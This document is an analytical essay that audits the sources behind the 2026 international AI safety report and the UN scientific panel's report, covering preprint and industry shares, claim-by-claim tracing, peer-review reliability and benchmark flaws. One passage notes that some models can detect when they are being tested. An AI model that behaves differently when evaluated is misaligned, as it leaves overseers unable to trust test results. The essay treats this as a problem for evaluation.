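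Of the first 100 references in the 2026 edition, 23 are research papers cited in a reviewed version, counting conference papers as equal to journal articles. This share is below even the climate panel's lowest figure, 36%. It is a minimum because, as in the comparison with public comments, some papers cited as preprints may already have been accepted. If 22 of the preprints had been, the reviewed share would be 45%, which is between the climate panel's two lower figures and still far below its highest, 84%.

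The climate figures are also 25 years old and describe a field that already had decades of journal literature, so they are more useful for showing how much the shares can vary within one assessment than for setting the level an AI assessment ought to reach. That variation is a good reason for an auditor to count by chapter. A single percentage for the Third Assessment Report would have hidden the difference between its volumes, and an overall figure for an AI assessment could similarly hide a difference between, for example, its chapters on capabilities and on safeguards.

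### How much of AI comes from companies

Industry authorship needs a different baseline, because if companies dominate a field, they will also dominate its literature, whoever summarises it. How far they dominate depends on whether one counts models or papers. The UN panel's figure of 91% is companies' share of notable models. Their share of research papers appears to be much lower, though the best available figures are a few years old.

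*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas searched the acknowledgements for companies that had funded the research. The share of papers with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a lower bound on industry's role, since a company's own researchers have little reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder. The sample also excludes NeurIPS, which was missing from the database. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the decline after 2020 might reflect companies publishing more through their own channels, which would fit the number of system cards and company web pages in the assessments.

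*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) used the affiliations printed on papers. Of 20,549 papers at the AAAI and IJCAI conferences between 2010 and 2023, 1,919 (9.3%) had authors from both universities and companies. This figure excludes papers that company staff wrote alone. The companies were also rather different from those whose documents the assessments often cite. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing took part in 612 of the joint papers and Alibaba in 544, but Google took part in only 57, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the ten most frequent participants. A share of papers at these conferences is therefore a weak guide to how much of the research on frontier models comes from the firms that build them.

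Companies loom larger among the papers that people actually cite. For 2018 to 2022, Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of industry-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with only public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers with no declared funding. Those groups made up about 10%, 51% and 39% of all papers. Multiplying each group's size by its rate gives 1.2, 2.0 and 0.8 highly cited papers per 100, so industry funded about 30% of the highly cited papers while funding only a tenth of the total. (The inputs are rounded, so the 30% is approximate.)

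This matters because influence among scientists is one of the interim report's criteria for a high-quality source. Even with no preference for companies, writers who looked for influential papers would end up with about three times as many industry-funded ones as writers who picked at random. Industry-funded papers may attract more citations because they are better, have better-known authors, or describe models that other researchers use and therefore have to cite.

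Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers more than the rest of the field does, and that they favour recent work. Assessment writers who found their sources by following the references in industry-funded papers would therefore come across more industry-funded research, and newer research, than if they started elsewhere. Gnewuch and Ruas put the first difference at about 2%, which looks small.

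The number of asterisks in the 2026 edition looks less surprising against these baselines. They mark 79% of the first 39 references, somewhat below the private sector's share of notable models. They mark 19% of the next 72, between industry's share of conference papers and its share of highly cited ones, though the true figure is probably higher because some asterisks are missing.

On this rough evidence, the writers do not seem to have favoured company sources much beyond their share of the available literature, but that does not make the sources more reliable. If nearly all the published information about a model comes from its developer, an assessment can cite company sources in exact proportion to the literature and still depend on that developer for the information it gives governments about the model.

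## Tracing the main claims to their evidence

An assessment can depend on company sources for its most important findings even if it cites few of them, and it can cite many without needing them for much. To measure this dependence, an auditor has to check whether each conclusion would still be supported without the company sources.

### How to trace a claim

The procedure has five steps:

1. Copy the key claims word for word from the executive summary and the list of main developments.
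2. Find the passage in the chapters that makes each claim, and write down its reference numbers.
3. Open each source and find the result that bears on the claim.
4. Record who produced the data, using the data code described earlier (self-reported, by permission, open or none).
5. Cross out the company sources, along with any others whose data only a company could supply, and decide whether at least one remaining source supports the claim on its own.

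In the 2026 edition, neither the executive summary nor the list of main developments has reference numbers, so the auditor has to match each claim to a passage in the chapters, where the wording may differ. Some sentences in the summary also combine two claims that have different evidence, and the auditor has to split these first.

The table below traces five key claims by Bengio and colleagues to their evidence. It classifies sources using the asterisks in the text and the chapters' descriptions of them, so it would miss a company paper that lacks an asterisk. The claims illustrate different kinds of evidence and are not a random sample.

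| Key claim | Main references | Who produced the data | Does independent evidence support it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly | 117* | OpenAI | No |
| Malicious actors use AI in cyber operations | 392*, 393*, 394*, 453*, 475* | AI companies, from activity on their own services | Hardly |
| Companies added safeguards because tests could not rule out help to novices with biological weapons | 2*, 7*, 32*, 33*, 540* | The companies that made the models | Not for the companies' reasons, and only partly for the risk |
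| Agents complete half-hour programming tasks | 98, 215* | Mainly METR, a non-profit | Yes |
| AI-written content can persuade as well as human writing | 376–386, with an asterisk only on 379 | Mostly academic researchers | Yes |

### Facts that only a company can report

The claim about users is the simplest to trace. The figure of 700 million comes from the chapter on manipulation, where it is the number of weekly ChatGPT users, up from 200 million a year before. The summary uses it for "leading AI systems". That is reasonable, because all the systems together cannot have fewer users than one of them, but the whole claim depends on a single industry-affiliated reference.

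Only OpenAI can count ChatGPT's users, and it also decides how to define a user. A person with separate accounts for home and work could appear twice. Outsiders can check the order of magnitude by surveying the public, but a survey would probably not detect an error of 10% or 20%. OpenAI has a commercial reason to report a high number, but its investors could sue if it fabricated one.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives a higher figure of more than a billion people using conversational AI every week. According to a footnote, OpenAI reports almost a billion for ChatGPT, several other companies report hundreds of millions each, and nobody publishes a comparable total. Adding the companies' figures would double-count anyone who uses two products. The panel's figure is therefore an inference from company announcements.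 The inference is probably safe, because the total would pass a billion even if only a small share of the other companies' users did not use ChatGPT.

The companies' evidence on cyberattacks is harder to judge. All five of the main references have asterisks. The chapter also has a table of quotations on how attackers use AI, and by a hand count, eight of the nine sources quoted there as confirmation have asterisks too. The ninth is about influence operations, in which a government or group covertly spreads propaganda, not about breaking into computers. Without company sources, the writers could still show that AI systems can help attackers. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, though a competition cannot show that criminals use such systems.

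In their list of main developments, Bengio and colleagues attribute the finding to AI companies. In the executive summary, they state without attribution that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are actively using AI. In the box at the start of the chapter, they call the evidence "strong". The sources are the same in all three places, so someone who reads only the executive summary gets the firmest wording and can't tell where it came from.

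The finding is probably right. Several companies have reported that criminals use their services, which is embarrassing to admit. Outside researchers can also check some of the evidence. For example, Google's security researchers described malware that contacts an AI service while running and uses it to alter its own behaviour, and other researchers can examine the malware once they have a copy.

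More specific claims have weaker support. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Outsiders cannot check that percentage without the developer's logs and its method for dividing an attack into units of work. Although such a report can embarrass the company, the company also has an incentive to publish it, because a detailed account of a sophisticated attack advertises how capable its model is and how closely it watches for abuse. Company reports also cannot show how common such attacks are, because each company chooses which cases to publish and cannot count the ones it missed.

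### Biological weapons and the February 2026 trial

The biology claim contains two claims. The first is that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The second, which most readers will infer, is that the models might actually give such help.

Company documents are the right source for why companies added safeguards. Outsiders can test whether a safeguard exists by sending the model requests that it should refuse, but only the company knows why it added one. The reasons differed slightly between companies. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "high capability" as a precaution, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic's tests did not show that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold, but the company could not rule out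 that further testing would. At Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert.

"Could not rule out" is a weak statement, because it would be true of any untested model. It reflects the companies' caution and the limits of their tests, and gives little evidence of how much a novice could do.

The best evidence on that comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Bengio and colleagues cite one that found the model helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. That study appears in Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4 (33*), so the company was reporting on its own model. Earlier studies, one of them without an asterisk, had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. A count of references would include the Anthropic document only once, although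 it is cited at least eight times in the section on biological and chemical risks, including for the decision on safeguards, the uplift result and part of a chart of test scores.

Without the company sources, there would still be a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. The study supports the claim that models have relevant knowledge, but it does not show that a beginner could use that knowledge at a laboratory bench. Outsiders have done little work on this question, for good reasons. Testing whether models help with real weapons risks breaking national security laws or international treaties, and publishing the results could be dangerous. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

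A randomised trial published in February 2026, too late for the 2026 edition to use, addressed the question more directly. The researchers gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

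With 153 people, those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, so only one more person succeeded in the internet group. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from these models, but it could not rule out a moderate one.

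The trial seems to be the uplift study that Bengio and colleagues mention as awaiting results and partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. If so, AI companies helped pay for it, and they might welcome a finding of little uplift. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient outcome afterwards. They released the results as an unreviewed preprint.

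Even a larger trial would not have shown what newer models can do, because models have improved considerably since mid-2025 and people may have become better at using them. A malicious group could also have more time and motivation than volunteers in a study. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to exist, so governments still have to rely mainly on developers' own tests of current models.

### METR's half-hour tasks

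The claim that AI agents can reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks does not depend on companies in the same way. It comes mainly from METR, whose researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, have AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which p is 0.8, and it is always shorter. Bengio and colleagues report that the most capable systems managed 50% success on tasks of just over two hours but 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Their half-hour claim uses the 80% standard, so "reliably" allows one failure in five, which they acknowledge is probably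 not good enough for unsupervised use in many workplaces.

METR published the study on its own website in March 2025. The UN panel's reference list cites a later version in the NeurIPS proceedings, so the method appears to have passed peer review. But the March study came out five months before GPT-5, and the half-hour figure describes systems from later in the year. That figure probably comes from METR's own updates, which do not go through conference review. A reader who checked only the paper's review status could easily assume that reviewers had approved the figure too.

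The claim would still be supported without the company source (215*). Anyone can pay to use a model once it is on sale, so another group could repeat the work, although timing skilled programmers on many tasks is expensive.

The half-hour figure is now well out of date, and the measurements have become less certain. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR remeasured the same GPT-5 model on a revised set of tasks and put its 50% horizon at 214 minutes, up from just over two hours. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR then made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot give reliable values above 16 hours.

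Estimates of the rate of progress also vary. The 2026 edition gives a doubling time of about seven months for task length. METR's January table implies 89 days for the period since 2024, and a chart in the UN panel's report gives 4.6 months since October 2024. All three estimates use METR's data, so they do not confirm each other. An assessment that relies on METR avoids depending on a developer but depends instead on one small organisation's choice of tasks.

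### Experiments on persuasion

The persuasion claim depends least on companies. In most of the experiments, researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, show them a text or let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again.

Three of the studies that Bengio and colleagues summarise in a table measured humans and AI side by side, and none of the three has an asterisk:

| Topic | Participants | Change after AI content | Change after human content |
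|---|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |

The propaganda study compared the AI's output with real covert propaganda, which was the work of professionals. The results vary by topic but are consistent enough to support the claim that AI can match human persuasion in experiments. University researchers can run such studies with any model they can buy, so nobody has to rely on developers to report the results.

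The same chapter also makes a more reassuring claim, that manipulation with AI is not yet widespread in the real world, and this claim relies more on company sources. The chapter cites investigations in which AI providers found little sign that people had widely shared content from influence operations. It also cites an industry-affiliated source for the estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. One of the company reports (392*) is also among the main references for the cyber claim. A company has more to gain from reporting that misuse has little effect than from reporting that it happens, so this report deserves more trust on cyberattacks than on influence operations.

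### Does the UN panel rely on what it criticises?

A week after the UN panel published its report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues accused it of relying on the kind of evidence it criticises (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). All five work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden. Their main subject is the panel's independence from governments and industry. They object, for example, that the panel names its donors without giving amounts and publishes no declarations of its members' interests, though they say this is not evidence of capture.

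They object that the panel warns against developers assessing their own systems but bases its capability claims heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores (results on standard tests) and the doubling time for agents' tasks. They argue that the panel should not do both without explaining how it corrects for the weakness of that evidence.

The panel writes that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluation methods, that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill. Its reference for this criticism is another assessment, the 2026 edition of Bengio's report.

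The sources of its capability claims are more mixed than the charge suggests:

| Capability claim in the UN report | Source | Who produced the data |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Scale AI | A company that sells data and testing to AI developers |
| Top scores reached about 95% on GPQA Diamond (science) and 88% on FrontierMath (mathematics) | Epoch AI | A non-profit that collects and runs tests |
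| The length of agents' software tasks doubles every four to seven months | METR and Epoch AI | Non-profits |
| AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code | Blog post by Google's chief executive | Google |
| Claude Mythos Preview found many unknown software flaws | Anthropic and Mozilla | The developer and a software maker that used the model |
| A healthcare assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy | Trade magazine | Probably the Russian company Sber, which makes the assistant |

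Tucker and colleagues picked two of the weaker examples. METR and Epoch AI produced the doubling times and many of the benchmark scores, and neither sells AI models. Tucker and colleagues could reply that both are "developer-adjacent", since METR gets early access to models from developers and OpenAI paid for much of the work on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Scale AI fits the description even better, since developers are its customers and Meta owns almost half of it. But if the term covers every organisation that deals with developers, it includes almost everyone who tests advanced models and no longer distinguishes a company's own claims from an outsider's measurements.

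The last three rows support the charge better. The claim about code refers to "AI developers" in general but has one source, from one company, which also decides what counts as AI-generated. The panel qualifies that claim with "reportedly" but gives the figure for the healthcare assistant without any such qualification. It adds that the assistant beat a "comparable foreign solution", which scored 85%. The text does not name Sber, so a reader would have to look up the reference to learn that the article is about a commercial product.

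For Mythos, the panel lists findings in the OpenBSD operating system, the video software FFmpeg, the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser, along with a benchmark score. Only the Firefox item has its own reference, an article by engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. They had to fix the flaws, so they had their own reason to check that the flaws were real. This is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, although Mozilla could obtain it only because Anthropic let it use the model. The panel did not copy the result carefully. It describes a 1,000% rise in monthly security fixes, from between 20 and 30 to 423, but the correct figure is between 1,300% and 2,000%.

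The argument also has a gap, because the panel criticised developers for assessing *safety*, and it can consistently accept a developer's report on what a model can do while doubting its report that the model is safe. A company that announces that its model can break into operating systems could lead governments to impose restrictions. This defence works fairly well for dangerous capabilities, but not for diagnostic accuracy or productivity, where a developer benefits directly from reporting a high number.

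Tucker and colleagues have better evidence for their complaint that the panel does not explain its method. The United Nations report warns in general terms that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, that some models can detect when they are being tested, and that companies exaggerate their use of AI. But the panel does not explain how it accounted for these problems when choosing its figures, and it gives most figures without a statement of confidence. The report also warns that developers set their own risk thresholds without external verification, and its references for this are two Anthropic pages.

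Two of the five changes that the critics propose would address this directly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would publish how it assesses evidence and use standard terms for its confidence in each finding. The other three concern records of the panel's deliberations, its members' interests and funding, and its separation from the UN secretariat. The panel presents the document as preliminary and promises further consultation with scientists. It says its next annual report will inform a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, so it has time to set out a method before then. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

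### What was tested and what is asserted

Even an independent result may not support the claim based on it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes criteria, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which researchers can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which they can only infer. Claims about constructs need much more evidence than claims about criteria.

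To judge whether a test supports a claim, the brief lists five kinds of validity:

- Content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: its results agree with an established standard.
- Construct validity: it measures the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at taking tests.
- External validity: the results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity: the test takes account of the effects of how people interpret and use the results.

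Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. It is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about science as a whole, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives little support to a claim about general reasoning, for which researchers would have to show, for example, that models with high scores also do well on logical puzzles and real graduate exams. The brief describes its ratings as subjective, and others might rate the support for the claim about science as a whole more highly.

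The two assessments word their claims about this kind of test differently. Bengio and colleagues write in their introduction that leading systems answer PhD-level science questions as well as experts do, which is close to what GPQA measures. The United Nations panel calls GPQA Diamond, a harder selection from the same questions, a "PhD-level scientific reasoning test". From that description, a reader could easily take the 95% score as a measure of how well models reason about science. Epoch AI's independence does not prevent this misreading, because Epoch AI would get the same score whatever the panel called the test.

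It is unclear how far METR's results apply outside its tests, which measured whether agents could complete well-specified software tasks. The UN panel infers that, if the trend continues, agents will soon do work that takes human programmers days or weeks. Bengio and colleagues make a similar projection but point out that the tasks leave out much of what makes real projects hard, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. They also cite a study in which an agent's code worked but still needed considerable human effort before anyone could use it in a real project, and another in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%. The caption of the UN panel's chart of METR's results also doesn't mention a success rate, so someone who reads that an agent can "complete autonomously" a four-hour task would probably not guess that it fails about half the time.

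The 2026 edition limits its claim about persuasion to "experimental settings", which matches how it was tested. The UN panel goes further and says AI has created a new system of large-scale persuasion and manipulation. Some of the panel's best evidence is academic and peer-reviewed, including a large experiment published in *Science* in which adjusting a model after its initial training made it up to 51% more persuasive. But participants in such experiments have agreed to read or talk to the AI, while a real propagandist has to get people's attention and compete with everything else they see.

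## What peer review and outside authorship add

Relying heavily on preprints or company documents weakens an assessment only if peer review and outside authorship make sources more reliable, and the two address different problems. Reviewers can find mistakes in what a paper reports, but they can do little about results that the authors never wrote up. For those unreported results, it matters whether the authors work for the company whose product they tested.

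### How often two committees agree

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested their review process by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%). Each accepted about a quarter of the papers, but the other committee accepted only half of those.

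*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the researchers found no sign that decisions had become less consistent.

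In the 2021 experiment, a paper accepted by one committee had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper the first had rejected. Acceptance is therefore real but far from conclusive evidence that other experts would approve of a paper. Rejection is weak evidence that a paper is bad. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that at least 427 had come out elsewhere, many at other leading conferences.

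More recent evidence supports this. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from the public scores of papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 that a second committee would have decided differently 20–25% of the time, with no robust trend over those years. It is an exploratory preprint by one independent researcher, and its method probably understates disagreement. For NeurIPS 2021, with four reviewers per paper, the method gave 21.9%, but the true figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%.

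Much of the disagreement seems to come from taste. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = f + b + e

Here f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After a correction for generosity, the shared view of quality accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation in scores.

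Reviewers at these conferences judge whether a paper is new and important as well as whether it is correct, but for an assessment, correctness mostly matters. Two committees can disagree about importance without either missing a mistake. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The experiments are therefore better evidence that conference acceptance is partly luck than that reviewers miss errors.

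### Mistakes before and after review

Reviewers do miss errors, including serious ones. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). Most were minor, but 24% to 36% of the papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how a reader understands or uses the results.

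The study has no comparison group of unreviewed papers, so it can't show how many mistakes the reviewers removed. It is also an unreviewed preprint written mostly by company employees. That matters less than usual, because the papers are public and anyone can repeat the search with another model.

Comparing a preprint with its own published version is a better way to measure what review adds. Nearly all the careful studies of this kind come from biology and medicine. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues compared the abstracts of 184 such pairs in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (2022). They found a major change to a main conclusion in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Only one published abstract contradicted its preprint.

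Other comparisons give a similar picture:

- In *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, the published versions included 4.7 percentage points more of the details on a checklist than the preprints did.
- In *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, 24% of 139 studies changed the conclusion in the abstract and 21% had important changes in their results. Some of these changes came between two versions of a preprint, so journal reviewers may have had nothing to do with them.
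- *An evaluation of the preprints*, which covers early research on the 2022 mpox outbreak, rates preprints and published versions as about equally good, and generally low in quality. Three changes reversed a study's conclusions.

*Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) reports very little difference between the text of arXiv preprints and their published versions. But the comparison was automated, and software that measures similarity of wording could easily miss a corrected decimal point that overturns a result.

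These studies probably make preprints look better than they are, because they include only those that reached a journal. Only 3–4% of the preprints Brierley and colleagues started with had done so by the time of their study, and those had presumably given reviewers little trouble. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found no published version for about 23% of computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017. Nobody knows how many of those had errors that reviewers would have caught.

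A research preprint on AI seems to deserve slightly less trust than a peer-reviewed paper. Its conclusion will usually survive review, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance of a major change if AI research resembles biology. The evidence does not cover system cards, which rarely have a reviewed version to compare them with.

### What a reviewed-only rule would lose

An assessment that avoided unreviewed sources altogether would miss much of the work on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) came close to avoiding them in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383. They acknowledge that their focus on reviewed research "inherently excludes a significant portion of the AI safety landscape", including preprints, company research and discussions on specialist forums.

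The largest group of the 383 papers deals with noise and outliers, for example how to train a classifier when some of the data has wrong labels. The smallest of the eight groups deals with undesirable behaviour by AI systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite this variety to argue that AI safety is much broader than preventing existential catastrophe. The variety is real, but their search rule may understate how much of the field concerns extreme risks, because researchers on those risks often publish elsewhere. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, had already noted that a considerable amount of interesting work never reached a reviewed outlet. They mention that one non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its research.

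The same rule would leave 23 of the first 100 references in the 2026 edition if it were applied to the versions cited. It would also remove good independent evidence, such as METR's updated measurements of AI agents. A later edition could not cite the randomised biology trial of February 2026 until a journal had accepted it.

Reviewed work is also older, since conference review takes about four months and journals are usually slower. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) reports that, in biology and library science, papers appeared in a journal a median of five to eight months after they appeared on arXiv. In 2026, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and xAI all released new models within the 12 weeks from 24 April to 16 July, which is less time than a conference review takes.

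In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) measured how old the newest model tested in each of 40 studies was on the day the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Iacono chose the studies for variety, with help from an AI system, and no second person checked the coding, so the figures describe this sample and not research in general. Not all the preprints tested recent models. In three of them, posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest model was about 15 to 24 months old.

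Slow review is only part of the reason published evaluations cover older models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the models tested with the best one available at the time, using an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores. The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released nine months apart. This gap existed before the papers went to reviewers, so it must partly reflect which models researchers could afford, had access to or chose.

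The 10.45-point gap depends on estimated test dates for most of the papers. For the 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. If the estimated dates are often too late, the larger figure probably includes some of the publication delay.

Iacono suggests that rankings and claims about what AI cannot do are the most sensitive to new models, while findings about trust or how people work with AI often last longer. Assessment writers could therefore require peer-reviewed studies for claims about how people respond to AI-written arguments and lose fairly little, but the same requirement would leave them with almost nothing to cite for claims about what the best current model can do.

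### What company authors can leave out

Reviewers can spot a mistake in a paper much more easily than a result the author left out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI review tools on them. Together the tools caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers might do better, but they too see only the paper. If a company runs ten tests and submits a sound paper about the three with the best results, reviewers have no obvious reason to reject it.

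Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that companies mostly influence science in ways that don't require outright fraud. A company can withhold an unfavourable internal study, publish the favourable ones, fund academics whose approach already suits it, and give data only to researchers whose designs it approves. Each resulting paper may be honest, but together they give a misleading picture.

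The choice of statistical method can also determine whether a result counts as significant. In one internal study, Meta's researchers counted an effect on users' well-being as significant if its p value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect) was below 0.1. A later collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard, correcting for the testing of many outcomes at once. People who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p value of 0.015, but the correction raised this to 0.076 and the researchers reported no significant effect. The corrected result would still have met the internal study's standard for significance.

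This example is less damning than it looks, because correcting for many outcomes is good practice and different teams ran the two studies. But it shows that a company with a stake in the answer can choose between approaches that look legitimate, and that a reader who sees only one of the papers cannot compare those choices.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues ask people who write summary reports to "emphasize and value fully independent research". They do not want companies and universities to separate completely, because joint projects can give academics data they would not otherwise get. An observer of the election project called its arrangement "independence by permission", which also describes many outside evaluations of unreleased AI models.

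Most of their evidence is chosen examples about social media, so it cannot show how often companies behave this way. The argument also applies to some AI claims more than others. Outsiders can test a chatbot's abilities by paying for an account, whereas a social media platform's effect on its users is hard to study without the platform's data. An AI company therefore takes a considerable risk if it overstates a score on a public test, but much less if it keeps quiet about a failed safeguard or a pattern in its customers' conversations, which nobody else can see.

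An auditor who finds a high share of company sources should therefore look first at the reassuring claims, especially those based on data that only the company holds.

### Gaps in system cards and evaluation reports

System cards and similar reports often lack the details readers need to judge them. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues found that most of the AI evaluation reports they examined omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. If a report doesn't describe that access, a coder can't tell whether a result was "open" or "by permission".

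The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models and how people use them. As Gringras and Salahshoor note, the average fell from 58 to 40 between the last two editions. The latest edition, from December 2025, added criteria and companies, so part of the fall may be due to those changes rather than greater secrecy. Scores also vary widely between companies (IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14), so it would be a mistake to discount every company's documents equally. The index measures only how much a company discloses, so a company could score highly for information that is wrong.

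Academic papers also often omit details of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before they answer, only 21.2% reported whether that feature was on. In Iacono's sample, seven of the 40 studies identified the exact version of a model. A developer knows which version it tested, so its system card may well be more informative on this point than a reviewed paper by outsiders.

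Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers tested particular models. Assessment writers who work from abstracts could easily repeat a finding about one old chatbot as a finding about AI, even if the study's authors were independent.

### When a company corrects the record: SWE-bench Verified

Developers hold data that nobody else has, and they sometimes publish findings that are inconvenient for them. The history of one widely used programming test is a good example, partly because peer review and company checks both failed.

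In SWE-bench, a model has to fix real problems in open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. University researchers presented it at ICLR in 2024, so it had passed peer review. Later that year, OpenAI had software developers check the problems, and they found that many had unclear instructions or tests that could reject a correct fix. OpenAI then worked with the original researchers to release 500 problems that passed this check as SWE-bench Verified.

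AI companies soon used the new version to advertise their progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2%, its GPT-5 scored 74.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 80.8%.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also showed that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The Decoder covered the decision in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

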